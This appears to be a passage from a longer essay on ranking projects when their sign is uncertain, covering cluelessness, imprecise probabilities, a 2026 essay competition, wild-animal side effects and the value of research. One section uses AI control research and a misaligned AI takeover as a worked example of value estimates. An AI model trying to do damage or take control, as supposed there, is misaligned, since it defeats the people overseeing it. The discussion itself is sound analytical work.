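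A second defence is that a first ranking can leave out small corrections. The table shows how much backfire changes a logarithmic score if harm and help are equally large and one point represents a factor of ten.

| Chance that an effect is harmful | Value left after allowing for harm | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −0.1 |
| 30% | 40% | −0.4 |
| 45% | 10% | −1.0 |
| 49% | 2% | −1.7 |
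| 50% or more | Zero or less | No score possible |

The 80,000 Hours solvability scale covers a factor of 10,000, or four of these points, so even a 30% chance of harm makes only a modest difference. An analyst who is sure that a project falls in the first two rows can reasonably ignore the chance of harm in a rough comparison. Near a 50% chance of harm, small changes in that chance matter a great deal, and above 50% the score is meaningless. If harms are larger than benefits, both happen at a lower chance of harm.

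Another defence from Tarsney is that a project's effects probably differ by orders of magnitude, so little is lost by counting only the largest. This works if the intended effect is the largest, but critics say that the main effect of some disputed projects was one nobody intended. If a safety technique makes AI slightly safer but also helps to start a race between the biggest technology companies, the race may matter ten times as much. An analyst who counts only the gain in safety would then get both the sign and the size of the net effect wrong.

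Assuming a positive sign is safest for projects like air filters or asteroid surveys, which act directly on the hazard and give other people little reason to change their behaviour. It is least safe for projects that work by influencing rivals' decisions or that produce knowledge with dangerous uses. For these, an analyst should estimate the chance of harm before scoring the project. A rough estimate may be enough, since the analyst first needs to know whether that chance is well below the break-even point.

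## How to choose when the sign is unknown

Sometimes nobody can make even a rough estimate of the chance of harm. The people who disagree about RLHF, or about whether anyone should have founded Anthropic, know the same history but have no agreed way to weigh the good against the bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and they disagree about how common it is and what someone facing it should do.

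### Simple and complex cluelessness

Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays them both by a few seconds. Each of them then gets in the way of slightly different people, some of whom reach home at a different moment and conceive a different child. What that child and its descendants do will probably matter far more than one safe crossing. Greaves's *Cluelessness* uses this example to argue that the effects of an act neither die away nor cancel out. The number of people affected grows with each generation. If an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each as likely to do one unit of good as one unit of harm, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects.

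Nobody can therefore know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best. But Greaves argues that such effects cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and no evidence suggests that either is more likely to. This is simple cluelessness, and it is no reason not to help her. The argument relies on the principle that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when no evidence favours one of them, which can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could put the chance that it is red at a half (red or not red) or at a tenth (if there are ten possible colours). Greaves thinks the principle is much less problematic than its critics suppose.

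Complex cluelessness means having weighty reasons on both sides and no principled way to balance them. RLHF may have saved months of safety work, and it may have helped to start a race. Both claims are specific and have evidence behind them, but they aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Greaves thinks this problem is especially pressing for effective altruists. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

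### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think that a person with such mixed evidence should not settle on a single probability. They use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a whole set of probabilities. Suppose a project does either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and the chance p that it helps lies anywhere from 40% to 70%. Its expected value is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

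which runs from −0.2 to +0.4. Under the usual rule, known as maximality, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the set. The project is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

The project and the alternative aren't equally good either. If they were, any small bonus would make the project better, but adding 0.1 to its value only moves the range to between −0.1 and +0.5, so its sign is still unknown. Using the middle of the original probability range, 55%, would give a value of +0.1, but by assumption the evidence doesn't favour the middle. This problem also differs from the risk aversion in Rethink Priorities' work, which can rank projects whose probabilities are known.

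Some projects can still be ranked when p is imprecise. A second project with the same effects that costs 0.1 more has a range from −0.3 to +0.3. This overlaps with the first project's range, but the second project is worse at every value of p.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

How much imprecision matters depends on how wide the range is. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that when people consider the whole future, the range is too wide to show whether anything they do is good on balance. He bases this on unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of many of the possibilities and can describe the rest only crudely. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers many futures of very different value.

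His main example is research on AI control, which means techniques for preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. He sorts long-run futures into four groups and guesses a range for each figure. The table shows two of his calculations, in arbitrary units of value.

| Long-run future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, first calculation | Value, second calculation |
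|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in control | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research makes an AI takeover less likely in both calculations. It does harm in the second because the human future that replaces the takeover is worse than the takeover. In other calculations the research makes a takeover more likely, for example by making AI companies complacent.

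*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a later summary, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for its total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideally informed version of herself would give it the higher expected value. Second, she has no such reason if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse, whichever two acts they compare. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to another for its total consequences.

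Things can still matter on this view. People can still be honest because honesty is right, or kind because they care about someone. But DiGiovanni applies the conclusion very broadly. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online discussion held in August 2026, someone asked whether he had ever done anything justified by its total consequences, and suggested not kicking a puppy as a possible example. He said he didn't think so.

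The weakest part of the argument is the choice of which probabilities and values to include in the set. In the second calculation, a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than one run by a misaligned AI. Someone who finds this unreasonable will leave that valuation out, and may then find that the research is good on every remaining view. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer thread that opened in July, DiGiovanni says that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. He includes all the options whenever choosing one would seem arbitrary. Two people who accept his logic can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what is arbitrary.

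### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take unawareness seriously. They imagine medieval Christians who wanted to improve the distant future but would probably have missed the value of science and might have tried to spread their faith by force. Greaves and MacAskill still think ordinary expected value can handle unawareness if the analyst includes a catch-all for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Learning what the catch-all contains might change her decision, but so might any new information, and she has to decide with what she has.

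They also deny that the range is very wide. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They think it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

Even if success is more likely than harm, the expected value is negative when the possible harms are large enough. The claim about 0.001 lives is much stronger, because it excludes every view on which the work does net harm. That is hard to defend for AI safety as a whole, since some people who know the field well believe that parts of it have done great damage. But Greaves and MacAskill need the claim to hold only for the best available project, where it is more plausible.

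DiGiovanni objects that nobody can give the catch-all a precise value. He also refuses to assume that its good and bad contents cancel, because people discover possibilities through their own interests, friends and reading. The possibilities they know may therefore be a biased sample, and nobody knows in which direction. A questioner in the July thread replied that any reason to treat the unknown possibilities as lopsided must be something a person has thought of. If so, that person can weigh it like any other reason, and it might widen the range only a little.

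### Whether past reversals predict more

DiGiovanni also argues that because past discoveries have reversed the apparent sign of so much work, future ones probably will too. People who warned about AI thought they were reducing the danger, and later learned that their warnings may have encouraged others to found AI companies. Animal advocates persuaded people to eat less beef, then realised that many would eat chicken or fish instead, which kills far more animals for the same amount of meat.

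One participant in the July thread found this unconvincing. He said that Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" by 2011, and that he had probably read about the replacement of large animals by small ones in a 2007 post. He argued that people knew about both dangers but misjudged their size, which is an ordinary mistake. He added that effective altruists once talked constantly about finding considerations that would change everything, and have mostly stopped. To him, current discussions sound like more precise versions of those from 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people had known of these dangers only vaguely, and gave them too little weight because they couldn't see specifically how the harm would happen.

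Another participant thought effective altruism was too young to provide good evidence, and suggested looking back a thousand years. Chinese alchemists seeking eternal life are said to have discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have imagined modern war.

The objection weakens the case for unawareness but not the case for doubting the sign. An advocate who underestimated a known danger was as wrong about whether her work did good as one who had never heard of the danger. However, a list of reversals can't show how often they happen, because nobody keeps a list of the cases where further thought confirmed the original judgement.

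### Two replies from the August competition

The August discussion accompanied an essay competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

In his winning argument, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but denies that they make every option permissible. Two invented projects illustrate the argument. Their effects depend on how AI companies respond, and the chance that the companies respond cautiously is between 40% and 60%.

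| Option | Value if companies are cautious | Value if companies speed up | Expected value at 40% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +10 | −10 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Project B | −10 | +12 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither project is clearly better than doing nothing, but tossing a coin to choose between them is better at every probability in the range, so doing nothing is never the best option. Thornley recommends ruling out such options and choosing one that is best at some probability. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, liked the argument but thought that being best at some probability was very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable view and terrible on another, which recommends leaving to campaign for a pause.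 He would not let a recommendation with such weak support override other moral reasons.

Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality, a single probability assignment favouring the other option is enough to block a comparison. He proposes measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the project worth between −0.2 and +0.4, compared with doing nothing, this gives 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. A project worth between −0.01 and +0.4 scores 0.95, although maximality treats the two projects the same.

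Clifton worries that nobody knows exactly where the ranges end. If the lowest reasonable chance of helping in the first example is 30% instead of 40%, the project's range becomes −0.4 to +0.4 and its score falls from 0.33 to zero.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry by Jim Buhler, points to a similar difficulty in DiGiovanni's own position. Everyone trusts their best guess in some decisions, and it is unclear how coarse a person's understanding must be before they should stop doing so.

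### Farmed animals and wild ones

As a counterexample to complete cluelessness, one participant in the August discussion said that giving a tenth of his income to very poor people is better than taking a nice holiday. Another replied that people with more money eat more farmed animals, whose suffering might outweigh the benefit. Work to help farmed animals has the same problem, because farms occupy land where wild animals would otherwise live.

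Suppose a campaign against beef prevents 100 cow-years of suffering, and the pasture it frees supports an extra billion insects for a year (these figures are invented). Nobody knows whether an insect's life is good or bad, or how much it matters.

| Importance of an insect's year relative to a cow's | Net effect if insects' lives are good | Net effect if insects' lives are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | +101 | +99 |
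| 1 in 10 million | +200 | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | +1,100 | −900 |

Delon and Purves doubt that people can do much about suffering in nature (*Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*). Graham replies that unforeseen ecological effects are a problem for every cause (*If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable*, 2025). After talking to people who work on several causes, Graham distinguishes four ways of dealing with such effects and finds serious flaws in each.

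The simplest approach is to count only the intended effects. The campaign is then worth +100, whatever happens to the insects. But the choice of which effects to count is arbitrary, and a careless one can hide an obvious harm. A campaign that moved people from beef to chicken would look like a success to anyone who counted only cows. Graham thinks wild animal projects seem unusually hard because critics expect them to account for effects on millions of species but judge other projects only by their effects on humans.

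An analyst can instead assign precise probabilities. If she thinks an insect's year matters a millionth as much as a cow's, the campaign is good if the chance that insects' lives are bad is below 55%, and harmful if it is above. This method always gives an answer and shows which facts would be most useful to learn. But the answer may depend on whether she picks 50% or 60%, and she has no evidence for choosing between them.

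A third response, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide on the rest. Unlike counting only intended effects, it includes side effects the analyst can assess. But the verdict can depend on how she groups the effects. Suppose the freed pasture is worth x to beetles and −150 − x to worms, where x could be anything from −500 to +500. If she considers beetles and worms separately, each effect could be good or bad, so she sets both aside and approves the campaign at +100. But their combined effect is always −150, so if she groups them, she must count it, and the campaign is harmful at −50.

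An essay that shared second place in the competition argues for starting from individuals, since they are the ones whose lives go well or badly. DiGiovanni said this moved him towards that version of bracketing, but he doubts it would guide many decisions. A donation for bed nets will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody can say whether the good outweighs the bad. Setting aside the far future entirely would avoid this problem, but it would also remove much of the case for working on existential risk.

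The remaining option is to choose acts with few ecological effects. For example, making slaughter less painful may hardly change how many animals live. Commenters on *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* discuss looking for wild animal diseases that would be relatively safe to treat. Where food limits a population, curing a disease may mostly mean that more animals starve, so treatment would help only if the disease were worse than starvation. Very few projects pass such a test, so a donor who applied it consistently would have to stop funding nearly everything. Graham doubts that much existing work on poverty, farmed animals or AI would pass.

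### Research, reversible steps, advice and spreading money

Research that could settle the sign has the strongest case of any practical measure. The project discussed earlier has a 40% to 70% chance of helping. If a study costing 0.1 units would reveal whether it helps, a funder could go ahead only if it does. The study would then be worth p − 0.1, where p is the chance that the project helps. This is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it is better than both acting at once and doing nothing at every value of p in that range of chances. If the study gave the right answer only four times in five, it would be worth between 0.1 and 0.4, and at p = 70% it would be no better than acting at once. Greaves and MacAskill argue that research of this kind could be worth funding even if no direct project is yet worth funding.

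The calculation assumes that the study has no other effects, which DiGiovanni would not accept. For example, experiments meant to inform decisions have made flu viruses more transmissible. New information can also increase imprecision. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a reliable friend who knows whether the project helps reports that either the coin landed heads and the project helps, or it landed tails and the project harms. The funder's probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 40% to 70%, and the funder knows no more about the project than before. Imprecise probabilities do have this odd property, but it is a weak reason to avoid studying whether a project does harm.

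Reversible steps let people stop when they see damage. This works for a pilot scheme with quick, visible results, but not for a published technique or an escaped virus. Money saved for later can be misused before it is spent, even though saving looks like the most reversible step. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a public fund that would pay out when a good opportunity appears, and they consider a 2% yearly risk of misuse a conservatively high estimate. At that risk and a 5% annual return, each dollar saved should pay for about 17 dollars' worth of good after a century if misused money is merely lost. If each misused dollar instead does as much harm as a well-spent one does good, the net benefit falls to about 5.5 dollars, and it turns negative if the harm is one and a half times as large.

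Consulting others before acting is the standard remedy for the unilateralist's curse. This is easy when the plan isn't secret, but it helps little if the people consulted share the same mistakes. It can also do harm, since asking 20 laboratories whether to publish a dangerous method reveals to all of them that the method exists. It is better to start with a few people who have different backgrounds and no stake in the project, and to describe the kind of risk without the details.

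Besides reducing the chance of a very bad result, spreading resources can produce a combination that is better than doing nothing even when neither project clearly is. Dividing the money equally between Projects A and B does this, because it has the same expected value as tossing the coin. This works only because the two projects fail in opposite circumstances. If both did harm whenever AI companies sped up, dividing the money would not help. Spreading resources can also do harm where a programme is safe only when complete, as asteroid deflection might be if international control came last. A donor who funds half of each of several such programmes may pay for all the dangerous parts and none of the safeguards.
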